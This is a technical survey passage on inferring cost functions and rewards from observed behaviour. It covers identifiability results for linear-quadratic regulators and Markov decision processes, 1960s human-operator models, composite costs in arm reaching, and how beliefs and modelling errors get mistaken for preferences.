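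A computer cannot search over all functions or check infinitely many conditions, so Wang and colleagues approximate ψ and V by polynomials and keep ψ non-negative by building it from sums of squares. This problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. They prove that the expert's excess cost under the estimated objective goes to zero as the polynomial degree, and then the number of runs, goes to infinity.

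The average of ψ is a suboptimality loss, the kind that misled the observer of the investor. The two results are compatible because the noise in Wang and colleagues' theorem affects where the system goes next, while every recorded action is exactly optimal for the state in which the expert took it. The theorem would not apply if sensors misread the actions.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the estimated cost is the true one. Wang and colleagues give the example of an expert who always does nothing, which is optimal for both a² and a⁴ as costs, and they leave identifiability to future research. The estimated weights approach the true ones only when the solution is unique. Wang and colleagues aim to reproduce and extend the expert's control. On an inverted pendulum, controllers computed from the estimated cost handled unfamiliar states and errors in the dynamics model better than direct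 imitation did.

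## Observations that narrow the set of objectives

More records of the same behaviour improve the estimate of that behaviour but do not narrow the set of objectives that explain it. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (Zhang and Ringh, 2023) shows this for a regulator that minimises its average cost per step. The cost is generally not identifiable, and the paper gives the exact conditions for this. Its estimator still returns a cost whose gain converges to the true gain as the data grow.

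To narrow the set, the observer has to see the agent solve a problem on which the remaining objectives disagree.

### A deadline

Take the vehicle in discrete steps. At each step its position x₁ rises by its speed x₂, and its speed rises by the control u. Compare two costs:

x₁² + x₂² + u²

(x₁ + x₂)² + x₂² + u²

Since x₁ + x₂ is the vehicle's next position, the second cost uses the next position at each step where the first uses the current one. Over an infinite horizon in which the position settles at zero, the two totals differ only by the square of the initial position. No control can change that difference, so both costs have the same optimal control.

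Suppose instead that the run stops after three controls, with no cost on the fourth and last state. The second control changes the speed at step 3 and the position at step 4. The first cost does not depend on the position at step 4, so the best second control is −0.5x₂. The second cost does depend on it, which makes the best second control −0.33x₁ − x₂. Observing this finite run can therefore distinguish the two costs, although observing an endless run could not.

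Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018), in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, prove that this works in general. If the observer knows the controller's response at every step, and the run has at least n + 2 states, where n is the number of state variables, then only one state weight matrix Q fits. They assume that:

- the observer knows A and B, R is the identity, and the final state carries no charge;
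- the controls can steer the state anywhere and do not duplicate one another;
- A is invertible, as it is for any plant sampled from continuous time.

The vehicle example shows where n + 2 comes from. The last control is zero whatever the weights are, because it affects only the free final state. The control before it depends on the speed weight and the cross weight, and its two gains determine both. The position weight first matters one control earlier, so recovering all the weights requires three controls and four states.

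An observer who has only trajectories needs enough variety in them to determine Q. A set of n trajectories, each with at least n + 2 states, is enough if their second-to-last states are linearly independent. One trajectory can also be enough if it supplies at least n(n + 1)/2 informative control values, three for the vehicle, and these satisfy a rank condition. If Q penalises every deviation, the rank condition is also necessary. Otherwise, the rule that Q may not reward any deviation can determine what the data do not. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three state variables and a single run of 15 states. The equations leave one direction of Q undetermined, but moving Q either way along it would reward some deviation, so Q is still determined.

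All this depends on knowing how the agent values the end of the run. Suppose the driver has the first cost plus a terminal cost of x₁² at step 4. His total is then the second cost's total plus the square of his starting position, so he drives exactly as the second cost prescribes. An observer who assumes a free final state will wrongly infer the second cost.

*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (Yu, Ni and Jiang, 2026) proves that this ambiguity is unavoidable when there are fewer controls than states and the terminal weight is free. Its construction uses the same operation as Casti's. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* accordingly finds a space of state weights for a given time-varying gain, and needs a further criterion to choose one.

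To remove the ambiguity, Yu and colleagues assume that the terminal weight is a known multiple of Q and fix the sum of R's diagonal entries. The weights are then unique if every change to them within these restrictions violates the optimality conditions at some moment.

Yu and colleagues also show that a deadline can make the plant identifiable. Suppose the observer records u = −2x while the state decays at rate 3. The plant could be either dx/dt = −x + u or dx/dt = 1.5u, and no amount of data will distinguish them if the gain never changes. As a deadline with a small terminal weight approaches, the gain falls, and when it reaches 1 the state decays at rate 2 on the first plant and 1.5 on the second. Any variation in the gain is enough when there is one control, but with several the variation must involve every control. Where the variation is too weak, they suggest combining runs with different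 horizons or terminal weights.

### Every start and finish

Other control theorists fix both endpoints of each trajectory. In *Inverse optimal control problem in the non autonomous linear-quadratic case*, Jean and Maslovskaya (2024) assume the observer sees the optimal trajectories between every pair of points over every time interval. They let the plant and the weights change over time, which matters in robotics because a nonlinear problem resembles a time-varying linear-quadratic one near any of its optimal trajectories.

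When the endpoints are fixed, adding the time derivative of a function of the state to the cost never changes the optimal control, so costs are compared only within a canonical class. Two different costs in that class can share all their optimal trajectories only if the problem has a product structure. The earlier example, in which two controls each move their own coordinate, has this structure, and the cost x₁² + u₁² + c(x₂² + u₂²) gives the same behaviour for every positive c. For plants and weights that do not change over time, uniqueness has also been proved to be generic, meaning that the ambiguous cases are exceptional.

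Generic uniqueness can still be of little practical use. Suppose the second control also moves the first coordinate, at 1% of the strength, and the observer knows everything except c. The problem no longer splits, and c is identifiable. But c affects almost nothing except the second control's response to the first coordinate, which has a gain of about 0.005/c. To tell c = 1 from c = 100, the observer must distinguish a gain of 0.005 from one of 0.00005, when the other gains are about 1. It is similarly hard to infer how someone weighs two projects that almost never compete for their time.

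### A controller that keeps replanning

Many controllers plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first step, and then plan again from wherever they are, a method called receding-horizon control. The end of the planning period moves forward with each new plan, so the controller never reaches it, and an observer sees only the first action of each plan.

Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, work out what such data can reveal. The observer knows the plant and the planning horizon. The cost may include linear terms as well as quadratic ones, as it would if the controller had a target other than zero, and the normalization fixes the sum of R's diagonal entries at 1. The first action is then always an affine function of the current state,

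u = Mx + b,

where the matrix M and the offset b depend on the cost.

Two limits on the number of unknown weights p follow. With m controls, K observed pairs of state and action contain Km numbers, so p can be at most Km. The second limit does not depend on K. Every pair comes from the same M and b, which together have m(n + 1) entries, so p can be at most m(n + 1). If the cost has no linear terms, b is zero and this limit is mn. The second limit did not apply to Zhang and colleagues because the gain changes at every step in a run with a fixed deadline.

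Meeting these limits is necessary but not sufficient to identify the cost. To test identifiability exactly, Jin and colleagues treat the unseen later actions of each plan as extra unknowns and solve the resulting polynomial equations. The cost is identifiable if the equations have exactly one admissible solution.

They then find that a new observation adds nothing if its state lies in the affine hull of the states already observed. The hull of two points is the line through them, and the hull of three points that are not in line is a plane. Affine functions that agree at the observed states agree throughout the hull, so every cost that reproduces the earlier actions predicts the same action there, and a new observation cannot rule any of them out. Without linear terms, the hull may also include the origin, which makes more observations redundant. For the vehicle, two observed states are then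 enough, unless one is a multiple of the other, and every later one is redundant.

The same argument shows that inside the hull, any cost that fits the data predicts the agent's action exactly, even if it is the wrong cost. Outside the hull, the error is at most the distance to the hull times the difference between the inferred M and the true one. An observer cannot calculate this bound without some independent limit on the true M.

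When only the linear terms are unknown, M is known and one exact observation determines b, so further observations add no information. The observer can then predict every action at that horizon, but can never identify the linear terms on state and control jointly, because together they have n + m unknown entries and b has only m.

These guarantees hold for the planning horizon that the observer saw. To test prediction at other horizons, Jin and colleagues simulated a vehicle much like the double integrator, with Q entries of 2 for position, 0.8 for speed and 0.25 for the cross weight, and a known R of 0.05. The expert planned 10 steps ahead, and the observer received K = 8 pairs from one run. They compared three methods on 1,000 new states, for an expert that plans only 4 or 2 steps ahead:

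- infer Q with the correct planning scheme, then plan again at the new horizon;
- fit a gain directly to the observed actions and keep it;
- infer Q on the wrong assumption that the 8 actions formed a single plan with a deadline, then plan again.

They repeated the test with noise in the recorded actions equal to 5% of their typical size. The table gives the mean error in the predicted action.

| Method | Horizon 4, exact data | Horizon 2, exact data | Horizon 4, noisy data | Horizon 2, noisy data |
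|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred cost, correct scheme | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Fitted gain | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |
| Inferred cost, wrong scheme | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

The fitted gain fails because a planner with a shorter horizon reacts less. Under the true cost, the gain on position and speed is about [3.73, 3.62] at horizon 10, [3.05, 3.42] at horizon 4 and [1.95, 2.98] at horizon 2. The fitted gain stays at the horizon-10 value.

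The second limit explains why the inferred cost is wrong even with exact data. Q has three unknown entries but mn is only 2, so the data cannot determine Q. On this plant, as on the double integrator, the actions of a planner with a long horizon hardly depend on the cross weight. Lowering that weight from 0.25 to 0.08 changes the horizon-10 gain by less than 0.01, but it moves the horizon-2 gain to about [1.54, 2.87]. This change in Q has the same overall size, 0.24, as the error that Jin and colleagues report in their inferred Q. Noise barely affected the method's errors, which also suggests that ambiguity is their main source. A few actions from the same controller at horizon 2 would determine the cross weight.

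The advantage of knowing the planning scheme is less certain. Knowing it halved the error with exact data, but with 5% noise the wrong scheme did about as well at horizon 2. The experiment covers one plant and one run, so it shows that re-planning with an inferred cost can beat copying, but not how often the choice of scheme matters.

### A second discount factor or a second environment

A noisy agent's policy in a Markov decision process depends on both the immediate rewards and the value of the states its actions lead to. Observing two agents with the same reward in different circumstances can separate these two influences, and Cao and colleagues give the condition the circumstances must meet.

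At a discount factor of 0.9, the noisy kitchen agent from the previous section heads for the kitchen 71% of the time, and so does an agent whose reward is the copy, the logarithm of each observed probability. At a discount factor of 0.5, the first agent's rate falls to 62%, because it gives less weight to being in the kitchen later, while the second's stays at 71%, because its reward is for the move itself.

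The general condition concerns shaping. A change in the reward that shows in neither agent's behaviour must be a shaping term for both:

w(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a)w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′|s, a)w̃(s′) for every s and a,

where the marks denote the second agent's discount factor, transitions and potential. Cao and colleagues call the pair of problems value-distinguishing if this forces w or w̃ to be constant, and a reward that fits both agents is then unique up to a constant. With n states and k actions there are nk equations in 2n unknowns, and constant potentials always solve them, so the equations must have rank 2n − 1. Each additional expert brings n more unknowns and nk more equations.

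Observing behaviour under changed circumstances doesn't always narrow the set of objectives. For the night guard who must change floors on every round, any potential that depends only on the floor gives the same shaping term for all his actions. A second guard with a different discount factor doesn't help, because a suitable potential gives the same term for him too. Moving the first guard to a second building with the same rule doesn't help either. For linear-quadratic problems, however, Cao and colleagues find that two different discount rates are always enough. In the vehicle example, the invisible changes at discount rate ρ are the multiples of 2x₁x₂ − ρx₁², so no nonzero change is invisible at two different rates.

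Two problems can also be technically different but too similar to be useful. If the observer knows the kitchen agent's policy at 0.9 exactly, about 100 decisions at 0.5 separate the true reward from the copy by two standard errors. At 0.89, the log odds under the two rewards differ by only 0.01, and the same separation takes nearly 200,000 decisions. Cao and colleagues make the general point in terms of how well conditioned the equations are. Yu and colleagues do the same for regulators, using three computable numbers. As these approach zero, small errors in the data become large errors in the weights.

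### A deadline in a Markov decision process

A deadline helps distinguish the two rewards here for the same reason as in the regulator. If the kitchen agent has two decisions left and no reward for where it ends up, it chooses the kitchen 71% of the time on the first decision and 50% on the second, when its next room no longer affects its reward. The agent with the copying reward chooses the kitchen 71% of the time on both decisions.

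Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is then unique up to a constant under four conditions. The reward must not change over time, and the observer must know the final reward. From the starting state, the agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps. Its possible action sequences must also divide its time among the states in as many independent ways as there are states. In a deterministic environment, it is enough that the agent can stay where it starts and can reach every state within d moves, if the horizon is at least d + 1. For the two rooms, d is 1, so two decisions suffice. The guard again fails to meet the conditions, since after any given number of rounds he can be on only one of the floors.

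The requirement to know the final reward matches the control result on terminal weights, since a free final reward could absorb any shaping term.

### Tasks that the observer chooses

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how an observer can measure an agent's reward, even when the agent is exactly optimal, by adding known rewards to it. The agent's own reward for each state stays the same across tasks. Each task adds a known reward, and the agent acts optimally for the sum.

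An observer who can choose the agent's tasks can narrow down its reward by binary search. Suppose that in every room the agent can either stay or leave for the hall for good, and count the hall's reward as zero. The agent's own reward in the kitchen is 0.3, but the observer knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With no task reward the agent stays, so its own reward is at least zero. If the task adds a penalty of 0.5 for staying in the kitchen, the agent leaves, and if the penalty is 0.25, it stays, so its own reward is between 0.25 and 0.5. Ten demonstrations narrow the range to a width of about 0.002. The search runs in all the rooms at once, so the number of demonstrations does not grow with the number of rooms.

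The known penalty supplies a unit for the rewards, which the agent's behaviour alone did not. Amin and colleagues add that a slightly longer proof works when the observer can change only the environment, as in an unpublished 2016 paper by Amin and Singh. For instance, the observer could offer an agent in the kitchen a door that leads to the pantry with probability p and otherwise to the hall, with no way back, and vary p. An agent with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 for hall, kitchen and pantry takes the door once p exceeds 0.5. Without a known reward to set the unit, this method determines the rewards only up to scale and shift.

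An observer usually cannot choose the tasks. For that case, Amin and colleagues settle for limiting the number of mistakes a machine makes when acting for a person, rather than identifying the person's reward. The person demonstrates the right behaviour only when the machine's policy for a task falls short by more than ε. The machine keeps an ellipsoid that contains the person's reward and acts on the reward at its centre. Each mistake shows that the centre is wrong and rules out half of the ellipsoid. For any sequence of tasks, the machine makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes, where d is one less than the number of states. For 11 states and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,570. Some sequences of tasks force any method to make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

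The machine may never learn the reward this way. If the same task recurs forever, one demonstration is enough to prevent further mistakes, but the machine learns nothing more. It can still make a mistake when a different task follows a long series of similar ones, because the guarantee limits the number of mistakes but not when they occur.

In an intermediate case, the environment is fixed but the observer chooses the task rewards. The time spent in each state must then vary in every direction across the available policies. The guard's policies do not meet this condition because he spends the same time upstairs whatever he does, so no bonus will reveal how much he likes it there.

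The state where a demonstration starts also matters. When the machine errs partway through a task, a new demonstration from the beginning may never reach the state where the machine went wrong. Amin and colleagues therefore have the person start from that state.

### The same requirement in both fields

| What varies | Agent | Main condition | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left before a deadline (Zhang and colleagues) | Regulator | At least n + 2 states, known R and terminal weight | Q |
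| Start, finish and duration (Jean and Maslovskaya) | Regulator | No split into independent parts | The cost, within a canonical class |
| Only the state (Jin and colleagues) | Replanning regulator | At most mn unknown weights without linear terms, m(n + 1) with them | At least the first actions inside the hull |
| Discount factor or dynamics (Cao and colleagues) | Noisy | No non-constant shaping term common to both problems | The reward, up to a constant |
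| Time left before a deadline (Cao and colleagues) | Noisy | Known final reward, sufficiently varied paths | The reward, up to a constant |
| Known task rewards (Amin and colleagues) | Exact | Freedom to choose the tasks | A state reward, to any accuracy, up to a constant |

Observing a regulator in a few independent states is enough to determine its whole gain, so further observations of the same problem are redundant. Observations of a finite Markov decision process stay useful for longer, because each new state can add information.

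Every row except the third relies on the objective staying the same while the problem changes. A commuter who drives faster when he is late may have the same cost function and less time, or he may mind speed less on those days. In the second case, Cao and colleagues' equations may have no solution, which would show that the objective changed. But if there are only as many equations as unknowns, a changed objective can be mistaken for a fixed one with different weights.

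## Inferring what people are optimizing

To infer a person's objective, an observer needs an agent model, which specifies what the person knows, how they plan and how precisely they act. Assuming the wrong planning horizon led to the wrong cost function even for a simulated vehicle, and people depart from the usual models in many more ways. Engineers encountered this problem as soon as they applied Kalman's results to people.

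### Human operators in 1965

Obermayer and Muckler worked on manual tracking, in which a person watches an error on a display and moves a control to cancel it. Engineers at the time often said that trained operators optimise, but could not say what they were optimising. Leonard had used a computer to vary the parameters in models of human operators, and concluded in 1960 that trained people often come close to the smallest mean squared error. The exception was pilots in a simulated F-80, who worked the ailerons loosely and concentrated on pitch.

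Obermayer and Muckler worked backwards instead, from published linear models that describe an operator by a gain, one or two lags and sometimes a reaction delay. To solve the Riccati equation for the cost, they assumed that:

- the reaction delay is not part of the operator's attempt to do well, so the model can leave it out;
- R is 1 and all cross weights are zero, which leaves one unknown weight per state variable;
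- the cost is quadratic, with no charge on the final state, because the subjects had no instructions about how a trial should end;
- no two lags are equal. Adams's models had a pair of equal lags, so they used two slightly different ones instead.

They also warned that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some loss function. To exclude these trivial cases, they required that the control be able to steer the plant to any state, and that the control law be stable and respond to every state variable.

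When the operator controls a position directly, the model has one state and the scalar formula Q = K(K + 2a) applies. Obermayer and Muckler had hoped for a steady Q, and pointed out that a constant Q would mean a roughly constant product of gain and bandwidth, which Elkind and Forgie had observed for one class of input signals. But in their table, thirteen cases from Elkind's experiments gave positive weights ranging from 6.82 to 507, a 74-fold difference.

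Adams's subjects controlled a machine that integrates their commands, and the combined system has three state variables: a signal x₁, its rate of change x₂, and the rate of change of that, x₃. Three of his eight cases are typical:

| Operator's gain on x₂ | Weight on x₁² | Weight on x₂² | Weight on x₃² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.2 | 5,345.7 | 1,037.1 | −64.4 |
| 23.1 | 4,902.5 | 288.9 | −46.2 |
| 5.93 | 256.9 | −31.2 | −11.9 |

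The third weight is negative in all eight cases. Read literally, these operators like the signal to accelerate.

The equations in the report's appendix show where the sign comes from. Let k₁, k₂ and k₃ be the operator's gains on the three variables, and let a₂ be the sum of the rates at which the model's two lags decay. Kalman's return-difference identity then gives

weight on x₃² = k₃² + 2a₂k₃ − 2k₂.

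Adams's models contain no response to x₃, so k₃ is zero and the weight is −2k₂. Any positive gain on x₂ makes it negative.

As with the triple integrator, a cross weight could replace the negative weight on x₂² in the last row. Nothing similar can remove the weight on x₃², because the rate of change of a quadratic in x₁ and x₂ never contains an x₃² term. All eight laws therefore fail Kalman's test at high frequencies, and no nonnegative quadratic state cost can explain them.

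Obermayer and Muckler suggested three explanations other than irrationality. The operators might be minimising something other than a quadratic, such as the absolute error. They might be estimating the missing variable from the ones they see, through a filter that the calculation did not allow for. Or they might be responding to x₃ too weakly for the experimenters' measurements to detect.

They tested the last idea on a model with two state variables, where the weight on the squared rate had come out as −44.06. They added a response to the rate and left the model's other constants alone. The added gain is about 5, against 22 for the signal itself, and the weight rises to +2.01. Adams's first case needs an even smaller response. With a₂ = 9.08, a gain of 3.04 on x₃ raises the weight from −64.4 to zero, and the operator's gain on x₂ is ten times as large. A response that a fitted model could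 easily miss therefore determines whether the operator appears to seek acceleration.

The data generally came from only one subject per condition, and the subjects may not have shared a goal. Experimenters gave them vague instructions to keep errors small and did not specify a trade-off between error and effort. Obermayer and Muckler wrote that until experimenters found a way to convey this trade-off, they would be collecting data from different subjects doing different tasks "at their own whimsy".

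### How ignorance turns into a preference

A model can also produce an odd cost when the measurements are perfect. Suppose a driver is steering a boat home and chooses a speed v to minimise x² + v², where x is the distance from home. He believes that the boat takes up the chosen speed at once, so his best choice is v = −x. In fact the boat's speed s lags behind his choice:

ds/dt = (v − s)/τ.

An observer knows about the lag and assumes that the driver does too. He looks for a cost that makes v = −x the best law on the real boat. With a weight of 1 on v² and no cross weight, the only answer is

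x² − 2τs² + v².

For a lag of 0.8, the inferred weight on squared speed is −1.6, so the observer wrongly concludes that the driver enjoys going fast. The driver actually has a wrong belief about the boat, but the calculation can account for that belief only through the cost. The same pattern appears in the operators' models, whose control laws ignore the last state variable.

A negative weight at least looks suspicious. If the driver had overestimated the lag instead, the inferred weight on squared speed would have been positive, and the observer would have reported that the driver dislikes speed, an ordinary preference.

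### Mixtures of costs in walking and reaching

Later researchers on human movement have mostly ruled out negative weights in advance. They choose a list of plausible costs and look for the weighted mixture that best reproduces the recorded movements. In the usual two-level method, an outer search picks a set of weights, an inner program computes the best movement for that mixture, and the outer search adjusts the weights to bring the computed movement closer to the recorded one. In 2010, Mombaur, Truong and Laumond used inverse optimal control this way to transfer human walking to humanoid robots.

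Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, applied the method to reaching. Twenty people with their eyes closed quickly touched a vertical bar, twenty times from each of five starting arm postures. The bar was important to the design because two well-known cost functions, the jerkiness of the hand's path and the change in joint torque, predict similar paths to a fixed point but different paths to a bar, where the person also chooses how high to touch.

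The candidates were eight costs from the literature, including jerk, torque, muscle effort and mechanical energy. For 15 of the 20 people, the best mixture consisted essentially of mechanical energy and the smoothness of the joint movements. On average, energy made up about 40% of the total cost and smoothness about 35%. The weights were harder to interpret because each cost has its own units. For one typical subject, a cost with a sizeable weight contributed less than 1% of the total.

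Berret and colleagues then fixed one mixture of costs for everybody and compared it with each cost alone. Joint smoothness predicted the height of the touch best, with an error of about 5 cm, against 8 cm for the mixture and 11 cm for energy. But smoothness got the curvature of the path wrong from two starting postures, and energy exaggerated it. The mixture got the curvature about right. A comparison of end points alone would have favoured smoothness.

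One person touched points all over the bar, and another became erratic halfway through. For both, the method gave energy no weight, and the fitting errors were 6.1 and 6.2 cm, against a group average of 3.6 cm. Berret and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can detect people with a different cost. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the method fitted each person's average path, and someone who touches the bar high on one trial and low on the next may never make the average movement. A third person had an error of 6.5 cm, but the method still gave them an ordinary mixture of costs.

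A mixture of costs has not always predicted movement clearly better than a single cost. In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, a mixture of three costs missed the hand's path by 5.5 cm on average and a purely kinematic cost missed it by 6.2 cm, a difference that was not statistically significant. The energy cost alone did worst, missing by 15.5 cm. The tasks differ, so this does not refute Berret and colleagues. But a small improvement is weak evidence for a mixture, because a mixture can always match its best component by setting the other weights to zero.

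### When the weights mean something

Suppose a woman likes to be near the window, at position 0, and near the stove, at position 2, and minimises a weighted sum of the two squared distances. She then stands at the weighted average, so position 1 means equal weights. If an observer records 1.1 instead, he gives the stove 55% of the weight, which is a tolerable error. If the window were at 0.9 and the stove at 1.1, the same measurement error would give the stove all the weight. When the candidate costs favour nearly the same behaviour, a mixture can fit the record closely and still have worthless weights. The bar helped Berret and colleagues because it made the candidate costs favour more distinct behaviours.

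*On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* (Colombel, Daney and Charpillet, 2022) gives a way to check whether the data determine the weights of a cost function. At an optimum, the gradients of the weighted cost terms and of any active constraints sum to zero. These conditions are linear in the weights and the constraint multipliers, so they form a matrix equation. A singular value decomposition of the matrix then ranks combinations of these unknowns by how much each one violates the conditions. If one combination nearly satisfies them and the rest violate them strongly, the data determine the weights up to scale. If two nearly satisfy them, measurement noise determines which one the observer recovers. The paper examines how the matrices behave at different noise levels, using simulations in which the true weights are known.

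A second check is whether any mixture of the listed costs can explain the behaviour. Miller, Bonnet and Jovanovic (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, test this by projecting the observed behaviour onto the set of behaviours that are best for some mixture. With the window at 0 and the stove at 2, that set is every position from 0 to 2. A woman standing at 2.5 is 0.5 outside it, so if the measurement error is smaller than 0.5, no mixture of these two costs explains her position.

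An observer who allowed negative weights would still find an explanation, with 1.25 on the stove and −0.25 on the window, and would conclude that she dislikes the window. But she may like the bookcase at 3, which was not on his list of things she might care about.

### Inferring beliefs and costs together

An observer can include a person's limitations in the agent model and estimate how they affect behaviour. For example, a woman reaching for a cup has only a rough sense of where her hand is, and her movements become less precise as her muscle commands get stronger. Her best movement depends on both facts, and an observer who ignores them will mistake her caution for a dislike of speed or effort.

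Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, separate the person's inference problem from the experimenter's. The person estimates the state of her arm from noisy senses and acts on the estimate. The experimenter sees the arm but not the estimate, and proceeds as follows:

- for a candidate cost, compute how a person with the given noise would best update her estimate and act on it;
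- keep a probability distribution over what she currently believes, since her beliefs are hidden;
- use it to predict the next position of the arm, score the prediction against the record, and update the distribution;
- repeat to the end of the movement, and choose the cost with the best total score.

They tested this on simulated reaches with three unknown costs: effort, final speed and final acceleration. The typical error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.027. It was 1.766 when the fitted model left out the noise that grows with the size of the signal. Giving this simpler model the correct average noise level, which an experimenter wouldn't normally know, still left an error of 0.702. The method also produced movements that looked like a rhesus monkey's real reaches to targets, although nobody knows the monkey's true costs.

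Schultheis and colleagues took the dynamics and the noise as known, reasoning that movement scientists often have good models of both and understand the costs least. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023), Straub, Koeppl and colleagues estimate the noise together with the costs, for nonlinear systems in which the experimenter doesn't see the commands. For each of four simulated tasks, they drew 100 sets of parameters, each with two costs and two noise levels, and generated 50 movements per set. They compared their method with maximum causal entropy, which doesn't model what the agent perceives. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true value.

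| Simulated task | Model with perception | Model without perception |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

An error of 0.93 means that the typical estimate was wrong by nearly its whole value.

The last experiment by Straub and colleagues is the clearest case of a belief that looks like a preference. An agent has to reach a target in a room with a light in one part of it, and it senses its own position less accurately the farther it is from the light. It goes to the light first to find out where it is, then heads for the target. An agent that liked the light would take a similar path. They simulated 100 paths of an agent with no liking for the light and fitted both models. The model with perception correctly attributed the detour to uncertainty, while the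 model without it inferred a liking for that part of the room.

The researchers simulated all the agents in the table with the same kind of model they then fitted. The errors therefore measure how well the method estimates the parameters when its assumptions are right, not how well it works for a person who updates her beliefs badly or believes something false about her own arm. Straub and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs the correct form for the dynamics and the noise, that it will probably be inaccurate when beliefs are far from Gaussian, and that ambiguous solutions become a concern with more unknowns.

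### What stays confounded

Different combinations of prior beliefs and costs can produce the same behaviour, so even an observer with the right kind of model may be unable to tell them apart. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) cites a 2021 paper by Sohn and Jazayeri, who call these combinations prior–cost metamers, after colours that look alike but consist of different light.

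Suppose a driver in a car park stops, on average, with his bumper 20 cm short of the line. He may think the car is 20 cm longer than it is, and mind stopping short as much as going over. Or he may know the car's length, judge the bumper's position with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 20 cm, and mind each centimetre over the line 5.3 times as much as each centimetre short of it. His average stopping place is the same in both cases, and so is the scatter if his judgment is equally imprecise.

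Changing the task can distinguish the cautious driver from the mistaken one. If better lighting halves the error in judgment, the cautious driver stops 10 cm short, while the mistaken one still stops 20 cm short. The test assumes that better light changes how precisely the driver sees but not his caution or his idea of the car's length.

### Wrong decision rules in inverse reinforcement learning

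Machine learning researchers usually model people with the softmax rule, and they have studied how much errors in that model matter. A wrong temperature, for example, only rescales the inferred rewards, so it doesn't change which policy is best in the same environment, but some other errors do change it.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give exact conditions for the errors that a behavioural model tolerates. Their main negative result is that no model in a very wide class can guarantee an accurate reward if the observed policy, or the observer's discount factor or transition probabilities, are even slightly wrong. They conclude that guaranteeing accurate inference in real situations may be prohibitively difficult.

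A small error in the assumed discount factor can change which policy is best under the inferred reward. Suppose the noisy kitchen agent has temperature 1 and a true discount factor of 0.9, but the observer believes the factor is 0.91. Every reward that fits then has the form log π(a|s) + v(s) − 0.91 v(s′), for any function v. Suppose v is 100 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. At the true discount factor, most of the v terms cancel, but a penalty of 0.01 × 100 = 1 remains on every move that ends in the kitchen. The log of the observed probabilities favours the kitchen by only 0.9, so the best policy under the inferred reward is to go to the hall.

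The result is a worst case over all the rewards that fit. If the observer also knew that the reward depends only on the room, the same wrong discount factor would change the inferred difference between the rooms by about 1%. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that a small modelling error has a small effect only if something else limits which of the fitting rewards the method returns.

Errors about what a person could have done are at least as common as errors about how he chooses. The driver who took the coast on 80% of his trips seemed to value it 1.39 more than the motorway. But suppose the motorway was closed for 60% of the trips. On the rest he took each road equally often, so the true advantage is zero. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such mistakes in 2021. It divides attempts to reduce misspecification into those that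 add detail to the behavioural model by hand and those that learn the model from data. Adding detail by hand works only for biases that someone has thought of, and learning the model faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem unless the researcher adds assumptions.

### Asking for comparisons

An observer can also show a person two pieces of behaviour and ask which is better. The person only has to judge, not plan or carry out a plan, so the observer can drop much of the agent model. Comparisons can settle questions that behaviour leaves open. In the two-room example, the original reward gives 1 for leaving the kitchen and 1 for staying, while an equivalent shaped reward gives 5.5 and 1. A judge who scores single steps would rate leaving and staying equally under the first reward and strongly prefer leaving under the second.

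This works if the judge considers only the single step. A judge who thinks ahead will notice that leaving the kitchen means having to come back, and will prefer staying by 0.9 under either reward. With a temperature of 1, he will choose staying 71% of the time. An observer who assumes he ignored the future will then infer that the reward for staying is 0.9 higher than the reward for leaving, a difference that neither reward contains. Using comparisons replaces a model of how people act with a model of how they judge, and a mistake in either model affects the inferred reward in the same way.

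### What to do in practice

A researcher should first check whether any of the candidate costs can explain the behaviour, using Kalman's test for a linear law or a projection like the one in Miller and colleagues for a list of costs. If the test fails, or the best weights are negative, the researcher should doubt the agent model before doubting the person. Obermayer and Muckler recommended looking at more than one level of the data. A model that reproduces the error on the display may still fail to reproduce the response to the error's rate of change, and that response determined the sign of the weight.

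When the test succeeds, the observer should report all the costs that fit the data to within the noise. For the woman between the window and the stove, an observer whose measurements are accurate to 0.1 should give the stove's share as 45% to 55% in the first room and anything from 0 to 100% in the second. Reporting only the best-fitting weights would make the two findings look equally certain.

Before choosing a task to rule out some of the remaining explanations, the experimenter should compute what each one predicts for it. Berret and colleagues did this when they simulated reaches to a point and to a bar. The same approach applies to the dark room and the car park, where the experimenter should change what the person can see but not what he wants.

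The best way to check an inferred cost is to solve the forward problem with it and compare the solution with behaviour not used in the fit. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2025), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, observe that researchers rarely use recovered weights to solve the problem again, even for the original data. Berret and colleagues did, but they compared the solutions with the same movements they had used to fit the weights, which covered all five postures. Fitting four postures and predicting the fifth would have been a harder test, and predicting behaviour in a different task would have been harder still.

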